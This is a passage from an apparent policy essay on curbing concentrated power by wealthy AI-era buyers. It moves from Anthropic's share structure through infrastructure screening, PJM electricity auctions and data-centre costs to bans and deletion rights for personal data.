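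Anthropic's filing of October 26, 2026 goes further, giving public shareholders almost no control. Fortune described the structure that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. The company's seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

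An outsider could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on every other share and still have only 49.9% of those votes. Keeping the majority off the market stops a hostile purchase more reliably than a high price does, because no amount of money can buy control. It also stops domestic buyers, whom foreign-investment screening would not cover.

The same arrangement concentrates power in the people already inside the company. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing voting control. If, for illustration, they owned 10% of the company between them, giving away 80% of that would leave them with 2% of its value and 50.1% of the vote. A decision that cost the company $10 billion would cost them $200 million and other shareholders $9.8 billion, and the other shareholders could not overrule them. People outside the company who depended on its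 AI would have no vote.

The founders lose this power if their holding company has fewer than three of them for 90 days, and the trust can choose directors who disagree with them. But both limits depend on a few people. A buyer who persuaded five founders to leave could end their special vote, though the buyer would still face a board chosen mostly by the trust.

The trust's authority has no end date, but the company can amend it, and such controls protect the public only as well as the rules for changing them. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that described Anthropic's structure as better than OpenAI's, but not as a resolution of the conflict between Anthropic's mission and its investors. At that time, a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement. A mission-driven body also controls OpenAI, under an agreement the company reached with state attorneys general in October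 2025. If that agreement got in the way of a stock-market listing, a critic in the same article would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask to change it.

Alaska's corporations and Anthropic both keep control away from outside buyers. In Alaska the votes belong to many ordinary shareholders, who can lift the restriction themselves, whereas a few people hold most of the votes at Anthropic and the restriction keeps them dominant. A ban on sale is therefore a good defence against a buyout when ownership is already widespread, but it would protect an AI-rich buyer if it were imposed after that buyer had taken control.

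### Land, stakes and control under the four questions

| Question | A community's land | A citizen's stake in AI wealth | Control of a leading AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over others? | Little from one plot, much from most of them | None from income alone; some from votes in bulk | Yes, over customers, workers and perhaps governments |
| Harm to people who did not sell? | Yes, neighbours and tenants face one owner | Yes, if ownership concentrates or sellers later need public support | Yes, if the new owner uses the AI against their interests |
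| Fixed supply? | Yes | No, a government can issue more | Partly, since few rivals can afford to compete |
| Hard to undo? | Yes, if the buyer's wealth grows faster | Yes, if the price rises | Yes, if insiders hold a majority of votes |

Land holdings should be capped, and large sales to outsiders should require a collective vote. Permanently banning each family from selling its land would do too much damage to credit and inheritance. The cap should count land held through other people, or buyers will evade it with the methods seen in Sinaloa. The government must follow the same rules when it buys land.

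People should not be able to sell or otherwise give up their right to future payments from a stake in AI wealth, but they should be free to spend each payment as it arrives. Every new citizen should receive the same right, so that it does not become a privilege of those alive when the scheme began.

Limits on control of an AI company should apply to insiders as well as outsiders. If no person or coordinated group could cast more than 10% of the votes, it would take at least six independent holders to form a majority, and founders could still sell their shares or give them away. Under this cap, investors might push the company to put profit before safety, which is a reason to keep a trust with power over the board. Its trustees would need fixed terms, and neither the founders nor the largest investors should control how they are appointed.

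## Electricity, ports and other infrastructure

A cap on who may control an AI company does not stop the company from buying other things, including systems that people cannot do without. A buyer who owns the only harbour on a coast has authority over the people who depend on it, because the buyer can decide which ships may dock and what they pay. Outbidding people for a system's output gives a buyer no such authority, but it can leave them short of something they need or raise its price, as when one buyer uses so much electricity that everyone else's bills go up. Governments have many rules about who owns these systems but are only now writing rules about their output.

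### Screening the buyer

Most rich countries use *investment screening*, in which officials review a purchase and may block it or attach conditions. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment, which the Treasury chairs, has 45 days to review a deal and another 45 to investigate it. The president then has 15 days to decide. In the EU, each country makes its own decision, and the European Commission can only give an opinion.

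| | Buyers covered | Cases in one year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Foreign | 325 filings in 2024 | The president blocked one deal |
| Britain | Foreign and British | 906 notifications in the year to March 2024 | Ministers examined 41 closely, set conditions on five and blocked none |
| EU countries | Mostly from outside the EU | 1,808 cases in 2023 | Of the cases decided, 85% passed freely, 10% passed with conditions and 1% failed |

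American presidents have formally blocked only about a dozen deals since 1988. Screening affects more deals than these, because buyers withdraw or change offers that seem likely to fail. In 2022, for example, Germany let the Chinese shipping group COSCO buy just under 25% of a container terminal in Hamburg instead of the 35% it wanted, a stake too small to veto major decisions.

The delay from screening costs investors more than the fees. The American filing fee is at most $300,000. If a merger would add $400 million a year to profits, a full 105-day review costs the companies about $115 million. Nobody can count the investors who never make an offer because they expect a refusal, so the total cost is uncertain.

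The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States has no say when one American company buys another, so it would miss a domestic AI-rich buyer. In December 2025, for example, Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to buy Intersect, an American developer of power plants and data centres, for $4.75 billion plus debt. Federal energy regulators must approve many sales of power plants and power lines, and they consider competition and prices. But they judge each purchase separately, so they could miss a gradual loss of control like the one the valley's families suffered over their farmland.

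Britain's law is better suited to the problem. Anyone, British or foreign, who buys more than 25% of a company in one of 17 sensitive fields, including energy and transport, must notify the government. British buyers were involved in more than a third of the deals that ministers examined closely in the year to March 2024. But ministers may intervene only to protect national security, and a loyal British company that bought half the country's ports might not threaten it. To stop such a purchase, the law would also have to limit how much of a region's essential capacity one owner may hold.

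### A chip factory that changed hands twice

Newport Wafer Fab in South Wales was Britain's largest chip factory, with about 500 workers. In July 2021 Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch company that was already a customer of the factory, raised its stake from 14% to 100%, reportedly for £63 million. The owner agreed to the sale, and ministers at first chose not to intervene.

Britain's screening law took effect in January 2022 and let ministers reopen deals completed since November 2020. They reopened Nexperia's purchase of the factory in May 2022, and that November they ordered it to sell at least 86% of the factory. They said they worried that Nexperia might gain know-how in advanced chips, and that its presence could keep a nearby cluster of chip companies out of sensitive projects. Nexperia objected that it had rescued a struggling business and offered safeguards. It sold the factory to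 an American company, Vishay, for $177 million, and the sale closed in March 2024.

The case shows that a government can undo a purchase, but doing so took two years and eight months even for one mid-sized factory. It also shows how much depends on the buyer's nationality, since ministers approved the sale to Vishay even though it gained the same control over the workers and customers that Nexperia had held.

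Undoing a purchase is harder when customers cannot wait for the company's products. In September 2025 the Dutch government took power over major decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia, fearing that its owner would move technology and production to China. China responded by stopping exports of the chips that Nexperia finished there. Carmakers in several countries ran short of these cheap parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

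### Golden shares

A *golden share* gives its holder, usually a government, a veto over certain decisions, with little or no claim on the profits. When Britain privatised the airport operator BAA in 1987, it kept a golden share, and the company's rules barred anyone, British or foreign, from holding more than 15% of the votes. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the arrangement illegally restricted the movement of capital. In 2006 a group led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA, which owned London's three largest airports, for about £10 billion. Competition regulators later made BAA sell two of them.

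In 2002, the same court had allowed Belgium to keep a golden share in its gas network. The share let a minister oppose the sale of particular pipelines, but only within a deadline and for reasons that a court could review. EU governments can therefore keep a veto if they tie it to specific assets and explain how they use it.

A newer American example gives the government wider powers. Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025 after granting the U.S. government a golden share, which allows the president to block plant closures and the transfer of jobs abroad. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois mill after the administration objected. The share is not for sale, so nobody can outbid the government for it, but an AI-rich buyer could use donations and lobbying to influence the official who controls the veto.

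### One price for everyone

A buyer of electricity in the eastern United States can affect millions of people without owning anything they depend on. The grid operator PJM serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. Besides buying electricity as people use it, PJM holds auctions for *capacity*, which is a power station's promise to be available when demand is high. *Drivers of PJM's Capacity Market Price Surge* (Shenstone-Harris, Mattioda and colleagues, 2025) explains that PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough capacity. It pays every supplier the price of the most expensive offer it accepts.

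Suppose a region needs 100 megawatts of capacity. Its power stations offer 50 megawatts at $30 per megawatt a day, 50 at $100 and 20 at $300. The highest accepted offer sets the price for everyone, so customers pay $100 a megawatt, or $10,000 a day in total. A data centre that needs 5 megawatts then arrives, and the grid operator has to accept some of the $300 capacity. Everyone now pays $300 a megawatt. The data centre pays $1,500 a day for its own capacity, while the other customers' bill rises by $20,000 a day for the same capacity as before.

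PJM's actual auctions have followed this pattern, though they are more complicated, partly because PJM buys a little less when prices are high. The prices and totals in the next table come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last column is derived from percentages calculated by PJM's independent market monitor and from the monitor's estimate for the latest auction. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study for New Jersey's utility regulator, reports the percentages.

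| Year of supply, from June | Price per megawatt-day | Total | Part due to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | No estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

The monitor attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the combined total from the last four auctions to data centres, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Much of this was for data centres not yet built, because PJM buys capacity to meet forecast demand. In the auction for 2027/28, these accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centres.

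Customers got little extra supply for the money. In the auction for 2026/27, data centres and other large new users raised suppliers' revenue by 82.1% but increased the capacity bought by only 0.7%. The latest auction attracted 525 megawatts from new and upgraded plants and fell 6,831 megawatts short of PJM's reliability target. High prices normally lead companies to build more, but a study cited by Lahvis and colleagues found that new gas plants had waited an average of 7.4 years for a grid connection agreement. Estimates of the cost of building a gas plant have also risen, from about $1,100 per kilowatt in 2022 to as much as $3,000.

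A cap agreed with the region's governors has held the price down since the auction for 2026/27. PJM estimated in a simulation that without the cap, the latest price would have been $554.72 and the total $29.7 billion. The extra $13.3 billion would have bought 77 more megawatts, although suppliers might have made different offers without the cap. A cap also discourages some investment, so it suits a period when builders can't respond to high prices anyway.

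*Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) argues that PJM's auction design, rather than data centres, is the main cause of the price increase, and estimates that errors in PJM's model of the grid cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Shenstone-Harris and colleagues point to retiring plants, the connection backlog and a stricter method of rating each plant's reliability. These explanations are compatible with the monitor's. Suppose the price rises from $100 to $300 only if a new data centre opens and a plant closes. Preventing either event would have prevented the whole increase, so the whole increase can fairly be attributed to each. The estimates therefore should not be added together, and better modelling could lower bills even if data centres kept growing.

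### What a household pays

From January to July 2026, data centres added $10.48 to the wholesale price of each megawatt-hour in PJM, or 9% of the total, according to Utility Dive's report of the monitor's figures. A typical household in part of western Pennsylvania uses one megawatt-hour (1,000 kilowatt-hours) a month. If its supplier passes on the cost evenly, data centres add $10.48 to its monthly bill, or about $126 a year.

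Bills rose by more than this after prices first jumped, because data centres were not the only cause. The increase was about $10 a month in Washington, $16 in Baltimore (The Banner) and $17 in the Pennsylvania example (TribLive). But the $10.48 leaves out the effect of data centres on the price of electricity itself and on the cost of new power lines. Maryland's consumer advocate says that households there will pay $1.6 billion over ten years for lines that mainly serve data centres in other states (Bloomberg, *AI Push to Add $1.6 Billion to Maryland Power Bills, State Says*, 2026).

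An extra $126 a year is an early, mild case of the outbidding that Kulveit and colleagues warn about, though it does not make a family powerless. Data centres respond to price very differently from households. At $325 a megawatt-day, a 1,000-megawatt data centre pays about $119 million a year for capacity. Since building and equipping it costs tens of billions of dollars, its owner might still build it at several times that price. PJM expects summer peak demand to grow from 156,000 megawatts in 2026 to 222,000 in 2036, so the pressure on households is likely to increase unless supply catches up.

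Most of the money goes to the owners of existing power stations. In *Data center power demands again drive record power auction prices* (2025), the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, a consumer advocate, called this a "massive transfer of wealth" from households to large corporations. These payments also give an AI company a reason to buy power stations. A company that used 1,000 megawatts and owned 10,000 would pay $119 million a year for capacity and collect $1.19 billion, so it would profit from any price increase its own data centres caused.

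### Making large users pay, wait or switch off

Some utilities now charge large users under separate rules. Since July 2025, AEP Ohio has required new data centres above a certain size to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests for connections then fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000. The drop suggests that many requests were speculative, though some developers may have moved to other states. Speculative requests can raise bills in PJM, the regional grid that includes Ohio, because customers there pay for capacity to serve forecast demand.

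In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centres. Joseph Bowring, who heads the firm that monitors PJM's market, told Utility Dive that PJM's rules make this pledge impossible to keep, because everyone buys in the same auction. He proposes that data centres contract for their own power stations, and that PJM hold a separate auction with 15-year contracts for those that can't.

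PJM planned a special purchase of about 6,800 megawatts for September 2026, but federal regulators approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*. By November, utilities had cut their forecasts of demand from large users so much that the purchase might shrink to 630 megawatts, according to analysts in Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026) reports that consumer advocates and the monitor then asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast. If they are right about the forecast, households have been paying for demand that may never arrive. Households can't easily recover the money, and the monitor has called the effect on bills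 through May 2028 "significant and irreversible".

A *connection queue* determines which users join the grid and when. PJM proposed in July 2026 that new large users should either bring new capacity or accept being the first to lose power in a shortage. Texas passed a similar law in 2025 for new users of 75 megawatts or more. Such rules may disrupt data centres less than they seem to. A study that Lahvis and colleagues cite found that the grid had room for 76,000 megawatts of new demand if those users accepted an average cut of 0.25% of their yearly consumption, or about 22 hours at full power.

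In late 2021, Ireland's grid operator in effect stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin, and it expected to continue until 2028. But centres that already had contracts kept growing, and data centres' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024. In December 2025 the regulator replaced the near-ban with a rule that new centres must provide enough generation or storage to match their own demand. Because the moratorium left existing contracts in place, a government that uses one has to act before contracts are signed.

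American voters are also turning to local limits. On November 3, 2026, they sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire that month. Such limits can protect a town from noise, water shortages or the loss of land, but they do much less for its electricity bills if it shares a power market with places that still welcome data centres. Maryland, for example, has few of the data centres that are raising its residents' bills, and a ban there would not affect the ones in Virginia.

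### Rules for the network and rules for its output

A ban on sale works well for networks that a region can't duplicate. The Netherlands forbids the sale of its local electricity and gas networks to private owners. The EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2013 that such a ban can be lawful if it serves the public interest. Unlike foreign-investment screening, the ban excludes a rich Dutch buyer as well as a foreign one. The public owner gives up the sale price and the chance that a private company would run the network better. A ban on selling power stations would be harder to justify, because new owners often bring money to build more.

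*Common-carrier duties* can limit an owner's power without taking the property away, by requiring the owner to serve every customer on fair and equal terms. A group of railways had bought the rail bridges and main ferry company across the Mississippi at St Louis. In 1912 the US Supreme Court left the group intact but required it to let rival railways use the crossings on equal terms. Since 1996, a federal rule, Order 888, has imposed a similar duty on the owners of long-distance power lines. These duties need a regulator who can detect subtle discrimination, such as slow repairs for a rival.

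Equal access doesn't protect households from being outbid by a rich customer, and may even make their position worse. A utility that must serve everyone who pays the standard price can't refuse a data centre on the grounds that its neighbours' bills will rise. Public ownership has the same limit. Publicly owned utilities serve all of Nebraska, so nobody can buy the state's electricity system by acquiring shares, but Omaha's public utility still postponed closing an old coal plant, partly because demand from data centres and other users was growing.

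Households need a reserved supply as well. A 1957 law set a precedent at Niagara Falls by reserving at least half of a new hydroelectric project's power for public utilities and cooperatives. A separate auction for data centres could do something similar across a whole region. In the earlier example, existing customers would still get their 100 megawatts for $10,000 a day and the data centre would pay $1,500 for its 5, for a total of $11,500 instead of $31,500.

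This works only if existing power stations must stay in the households' auction. Otherwise, a station that earns $100 there would sell to the data centre for up to $300, and households would have to replace it with the expensive one. The reserve would also need to grow with the number of homes, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to include hospitals and small factories. An equal ration for each household, like the kind Weitzman analysed, would be simpler, but a family with electric heating would run short while a neighbour with gas heating had power to spare.

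The four questions give different answers for owning a system and for buying what it produces.

| Question | Owning a grid or the only port | Buying most of the electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Power over others? | Yes, the owner can set terms or refuse service | Little directly, though a town may come to depend on one large customer |
| Harm to people who did not sell? | Yes, users face an owner they did not choose | Yes, everyone pays the higher price |
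| Fixed supply? | Usually, since a second grid or harbour is rarely practical | For several years, until new plants connect |
| Hard to undo? | Yes, as the Nexperia cases show | Partly; past bills are gone, but a regulator can limit future use |

Grids and sole ports should stay in public hands or under a strict cap on any one owner's votes, and in either case should have to serve all users equally. Power stations can stay for sale if the law limits each owner's share of a region's capacity, counts long-term contracts towards that share and applies to domestic buyers too. Electricity itself should stay on the market, but large new users should pay for the supply they need and lose power before homes do. A data centre with its own power station should count as having brought new supply only if the station is new, because buying an old one that served a town leaves the town to find a replacement.

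## Personal data

*Personal data* means information that someone can link to a particular person, such as where their phone has been, what they buy or what their genes contain. Unlike a town that sells its power station, a person who sells their medical records still has them, and both the person and the buyer can sell them again. Much of the trade runs through *data brokers*, companies that collect and sell information about people who are not their customers.

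*Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality* (2023) points out that data markets usually don't promise a buyer exclusive ownership. A sale of data is also nearly impossible to reverse. Britain could order Nexperia to sell a chip factory, but a company that returns files can keep a copy, or an AI model it has trained on them.

Data about one person also reveal facts about others. A child inherits half of their DNA from each parent, so a buyer of a mother's genetic test results also learns something about her children. Two phones that spend every night at the same address probably belong to people who live together. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) attributes the unusually strong externalities in data markets to easy copying and to such correlations.

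### Why privacy sells for so little

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how correlations between people's data push down its price. Suppose a firm wants to predict the behaviour of two very similar people. The first cares little about privacy and sells their data. The firm can now predict the second person almost as well, so that person has little privacy left to protect and will sell for almost nothing, however much they value privacy. The second person's data also reveals a lot about the first, so the firm can pay the first person almost nothing too.

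People often say they value privacy, then trade their data for a free service. In this model, even people who value privacy highly would do this, so the behavior doesn't support some economists' conclusion that they don't really value it.

In the formal version, the firm tries to guess one number about each person. The numbers have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is *ρ*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Each person's data show their number plus a random error, also with a variance of 1. *Leaked information* is how much data reduce the firm's average squared error, which is 1 without data.

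If only one person sells, the firm learns 1/2 about the seller and *ρ*²/2 about the other person. That leaves an error of 1 − *ρ*²/2 for the person who has not sold. Their own data would reduce it by a further

(2 − *ρ*²)² / [2(4 − *ρ*²)]

and the lowest price they will accept is this amount multiplied by *v*, the value they put on their privacy. The price falls from *v*/2 when the two people are unrelated to *v*/6 when they are identical. It does not reach zero because the data contain errors, so a second reading of the same number still tells the firm something.

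Under the table's assumptions, complete knowledge of either person is worth $100 to the firm, while each person values keeping that information private at $200. Selling the data therefore always does more harm than good.

| Correlation | Privacy a person loses if only the other sells | Price at which each will then sell | Firm's profit if it buys from both | Combined result for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
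| 0 | $0 | $100 | −$100, so it doesn't buy | $0 |
| 0.5 | $25 | $82 | −$57, so it doesn't buy | $0 |
| 0.8 | $64 | $55 | $9 | −$119 |
| 1 | $100 | $33 | $67 | −$133 |

In the last row, each person receives $33 and loses privacy worth $133, a net loss of $100. Someone who refused while the other sold would also lose $100, so refusing alone gains them nothing. The valley's families faced a similar choice once their neighbours had started to sell.

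If both people refused to sell, neither would lose anything, and neither would have a reason to sell at these prices. Acemoglu and colleagues assume the firm gets the outcome it prefers when more than one is possible. This assumption matters less if some people care little about privacy, because they will sell regardless of what the others do.

### When closing the market helps

The model supports closing only some data markets. If everyone values their privacy at less than the information is worth to the firm, the sales create value, even if the firm keeps most of that value. The market also works well if the data people sell reveals nothing about those who value privacy highly. Closing the market helps when the privacy these people lose through other people's sales is worth more than all the gains from trade.

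Closing a data market can make people better off overall even when their data is weakly correlated. In one of the paper's examples, a firm buys data from two communities of ten people. The correlation within each community is only 0.05. Members of the first value their privacy at 90% of what the information is worth to the firm, so buying from them creates little value. If members of the second value theirs at five times what the firm gains, then by the paper's formula a correlation of 0.08 between the communities is enough for closure to have this effect.

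Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem, and it can reduce welfare by splitting users between rival services. A tax set separately for each person would work, but officials would need to know how much everyone valued privacy and what each person's data revealed about others. A uniform tax could stop useful sales along with harmful ones.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose a trusted intermediary instead. It would collect everyone's data and remove from the sellers' data anything that helped predict people who had not sold. In the model, this always does at least as well as an open market or a ban. But the intermediary would hold data even on people who refused to sell, and the paper leaves open how to make it trustworthy. An AI-rich buyer would have good reason to try to acquire the intermediary.

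The same problem arises when a company passes on data it already has. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026) shows that other firms can use such data to set prices for people who never dealt with the company.

### Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data

Maryland's ban took effect in October 2025. It covers precise location, genetic, biometric and health data, children's data, and data that reveal a person's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or immigration status. Companies may not sell these data even with the person's consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Maryland Ban on Personal Data Sales Creates Stricter Compliance* (2025). That fits the model, since one person's consent does not cover the other people the data describe.

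According to the attorney general's guide, *Data Privacy in Maryland*, the state's privacy law applies to companies that handled data on at least 35,000 Marylanders in the previous year, or 10,000 if they earned more than 20% of their revenue from selling data. Governments, many financial institutions and publicly available information are exempt. Violations can cost $10,000 each, or $25,000 if repeated, but only the attorney general can enforce the law.

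The legislature provided no money for enforcement. The attorney general's office said in its *OAG Privacy Legislation Enforcement Status Report* (2025) that it had one qualified lawyer, who could spend only part of their time on the law, and no technologists. It had asked for four extra staff and expected to start few or no investigations on its own initiative. Connecticut, a smaller state, has six privacy lawyers and a technical expert. Complaints from the public can't make up for the lack of staff, because people rarely find out that one company has sold their data to another.

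In August 2026, civil rights and privacy groups accused seven companies of breaking Maryland's new data privacy law (CBS News, *Coalition alleges companies are violating Maryland's new data privacy law*, 2026). The groups allege that brokers sell data to police and federal immigration agencies (Joffe-Block, *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers*, 2026). If they are right, the ban has not stopped some of the sales that most affect people's freedom.

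Maryland had already tightened the law that July. The Maryland General Assembly's *Data Privacy Act* (2026) bars companies from knowingly selling personal data to any government unit that has carried out or supported civil immigration enforcement in the previous six months. It also extends the definition of sensitive data towards facts that companies infer. Without that change, a broker barred from selling health records could sell a list of people whose shopping suggested they were pregnant.

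A proposed federal law, the SECURE Data Act, would override Maryland's protections. The state's attorney general and 17 others opposed it in June, according to *Attorney General Brown Opposes Federal Legislation That Would Weaken State Privacy Protections* (2026).

### The US rule on foreign buyers

The US Justice Department restricts data sales according to who is buying. Its rule covers bulk transfers of sensitive data to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and to people or companies with close ties to them. A transfer counts as bulk if it includes the genomes of more than 100 people, the precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, or the health records of more than 10,000 people.

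The department began enforcing the rule in July 2025. The rule applies even to anonymised or encrypted data, according to Proskauer's *DOJ Begins Enforcement of New Data Security Program* (2025). That is sensible, because a phone's movements can identify its owner without a name. Violations can lead to civil or criminal penalties, according to Steptoe's *The DOJ's New Data Security Program* (2025). It is hard to tell how well the rule works, since nobody counts the sales that companies decide not to make.

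Data are easy to copy, so it is harder to exclude a buyer from a data market than from a port. A Chinese company that cannot buy data from an American broker might get them from a broker in a third country that resells them. The rule therefore requires American sellers to ban such resale in their contracts with other foreign buyers. It does not stop an American AI company from buying the same data.

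### Brazil's ban on paying for iris scans

Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, scans people's irises to give them a digital identity. In Brazil, it paid people in cryptocurrency to be scanned. The country's data protection authority banned the payments in January 2025, but not the scans. It said payment could interfere with people's free choice, especially if they were vulnerable, according to Biometric Update's *Brazil bans TFH from offering compensation for biometric data*.

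The company said it complied with Brazilian law and did not collect or store personal data. The authority rejected the company's appeals, and its board upheld the ban that August. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Board of Directors of the National Data Protection Authority upheld order*, the board was also concerned about how little the company told people about how it used their data.

The ban on paying for iris scans rests on Sandel's coercion objection. Brennan and Jaworski would reject it because people may give an iris scan for free, so they may also sell one. Their view is less persuasive if people don't understand the deal, since a quick payment can lead them to accept terms they would otherwise question. People also can't change their iris after a mistake, as they could a password.

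The data externality does little to support this ban, because an iris scan reveals almost nothing about anyone else. But if shops and banks began to require the digital identity, people who had refused a scan would be worse off. Banning payment slows the growth of such a system but doesn't prevent it.

### California's deletion requests

California lets people remove their data from the market instead of banning sales. Under its Delete Act, residents can use a state website, DROP, to send one deletion request to every registered data broker. The site converts each person's details into a scrambled code, and brokers convert their own records the same way to look for matches. Since August 2026, brokers have had to check for new requests at least every 45 days and delete the matching records, apart from exempt data.

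More than 550,000 people had signed up for California's data-deletion site by early October, according to the *DROP FAQ* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator. At least one data broker had deleted data about 99% of them, and at least 100 brokers had deleted data about 70%. Before the site opened, people had to contact each of more than 650 brokers separately.

These results are impressive for the people who signed up, but they are only about 1.4% of California's 39 million residents. Brokers can still use data about everyone else to infer things about those who signed up. Copies that brokers have already sold are not deleted, and the law exempts public records and information that people gave a company directly.

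Some brokers also avoid the system. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* (2025) describes gaps in registration across five states. The Office of Governor Newsom's *California takes historic action against data brokers* (2026) reports more than a dozen enforcement actions. In one, the regulator fined LocateSmarter, a broker that allegedly made people provide part of their Social Security number before they could stop it from selling their data.

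### When the company itself is for sale

A buyer can also acquire data by buying the company that holds it. American state privacy laws commonly do not count a data transfer as a sale if it is part of a merger or bankruptcy.

The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, with data on about 15 million customers. The drug maker Regeneron offered $256 million for most of the business, but a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, outbid it with $305 million. More than two dozen states sued, arguing that the company needed each customer's consent to sell their data. A judge approved the sale that June, and the buyer agreed to keep the existing privacy policy, including customers' right to delete their data.

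The customers kept their protections largely because the winning bidder promised to respect them. An AI-rich buyer could have outbid both bidders by offering $1 billion, or about $67 per customer. American bankruptcy courts can appoint an ombudsman to advise on privacy, as this one did, but they also have to consider creditors, who want the highest price.

Customers could delete their own data before the sale, but they had no right to delete a relative's, even though it revealed part of their own DNA. Deletion came too late for some people because hackers had already obtained data on 6.9 million customers, in a breach that 23andMe announced in October 2023, and some of the data went on sale online. The Maryland attorney general later joined a settlement over the breach, described in *Attorney General Brown Announces Multistate Settlement of Bankruptcy Claims Against 23andMe*, but a settlement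 could not recover every copy of the stolen data.

### What bans cost, and whether to pay people

Bans on data sales may protect the companies that already have the most data. Google and Meta can collect data from their own users, while a new rival may have to buy it. Even without a ban, large companies have reason to withhold data, since it can be worth less to them once competitors have it too. A ban should therefore come with a limit on collection. In Maryland, companies may collect sensitive data only if they strictly need it to provide something the customer asked for. This limit slows the growth of the largest collections, though it doesn't help rivals catch up.

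Bans can also hinder research. Some economists think markets produce too little data sharing, because data can lead to discoveries that benefit everyone. Instead of selling its records, a hospital can let researchers analyse them on its own computers and take away only the results. This is slower and costs more, but the researchers never have a copy they could resell.

Another objection is that bans deny people income. Acemoglu and colleagues cite Laudon (1996) and Posner and Weyl (2018) as supporters of data markets. Posner and Weyl would treat data as labour, so that people earn money from the information that makes AI systems valuable. That income would be attractive if AI reduced wages.

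The income might be small. The winning bid for 23andMe came to about $20 per customer, including the rest of the business, although companies in bankruptcy often sell cheaply. Prices are also low in the model when people sell individually. Suppose the two identical people in the table value their privacy at $50 each instead of $200. The firm would pay each of them about $8, even though each would lose $33 worth of privacy and the firm would gain $133 in total.

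Posner and Weyl also suggest that people could bargain through data unions. A union of these two people could ask for at least $67 to cover both losses, plus a share of the firm's remaining gain. If they valued their privacy at $200 each, the union would ask for at least $267 and the firm would decline to buy, which is the right result. But a union protects only its members, and an AI-rich buyer could try to win over its leaders. A public dividend like Alaska's would give people income without requiring them to disclose anything.

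A ban on selling personal data need not affect people who are paid to produce new material for AI systems. A mathematician who writes out solutions for an AI company, for example, is selling work that reveals little about anyone else.

### Profit or power

Companies buy a lot of personal data to make money, for example by targeting advertising or charging some customers more. A shop doesn't gain authority over someone by knowing their shoe size.

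But data can help a buyer gain power in other ways. Suppose the lowest prices that the valley's 1,000 families would accept for their farms range evenly from $400,000 to $1 million. A buyer who can't tell the families apart has to offer everyone $940,000 to get 900 farms, which costs $846 million. A buyer who knows about each family's debts, illnesses and plans might guess the lowest price each would accept and get the same farms for about $603 million. Data can also weaken the secret ballot, since a buyer who can predict how people will vote knows which opponents to pay to stay at home.

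Personal data give the most direct power to buyers that can already use force. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But government agencies have bought similar data from brokers without one. Brokers' data can also include union membership, citizenship and reproductive health, according to CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026). A government could use these data to find organisers or dissidents, and AI would let it search millions of records with few staff.

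| Question | One person's ordinary data | Sensitive data on a whole population |
|---|---|---|
| Power over others? | Very little | Yes, especially for governments, employers and anyone planning a larger buyout |
| Harm to people who did not sell? | Slight, but it adds up | Yes, because the data reveal facts about them too |
| Fixed supply? | No | No, anyone with a copy can make more |
| Hard to undo? | Yes | Yes |

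The supply of personal data is unlimited, so one buyer's purchase doesn't prevent another's, and several companies and governments can all hold records on the same population. Unlimited supply makes a buyout of most goods less dangerous because nobody can acquire everything, but producing more personal data would not reduce the danger.

Selling sensitive data should therefore be illegal even with consent, and the ban should cover sensitive facts inferred from other data and sales to domestic buyers. Governments should need a warrant to buy data that they would need a warrant to collect themselves. Ordinary data can stay on the market if people can easily have theirs deleted. When a company is sold, it should delete each customer's sensitive data unless that customer agrees to the transfer, so that an AI-rich buyer can't get around the ban by buying the company.

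## Attention and advertising

Unlike personal data, which companies can copy without limit, the time a person has for reading, watching and listening is finite. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has at most 16 hours of attention to give, and each minute an advertisement takes is unavailable for anything else. AI increases the competition for those hours because it makes messages almost free to produce without giving people more time.

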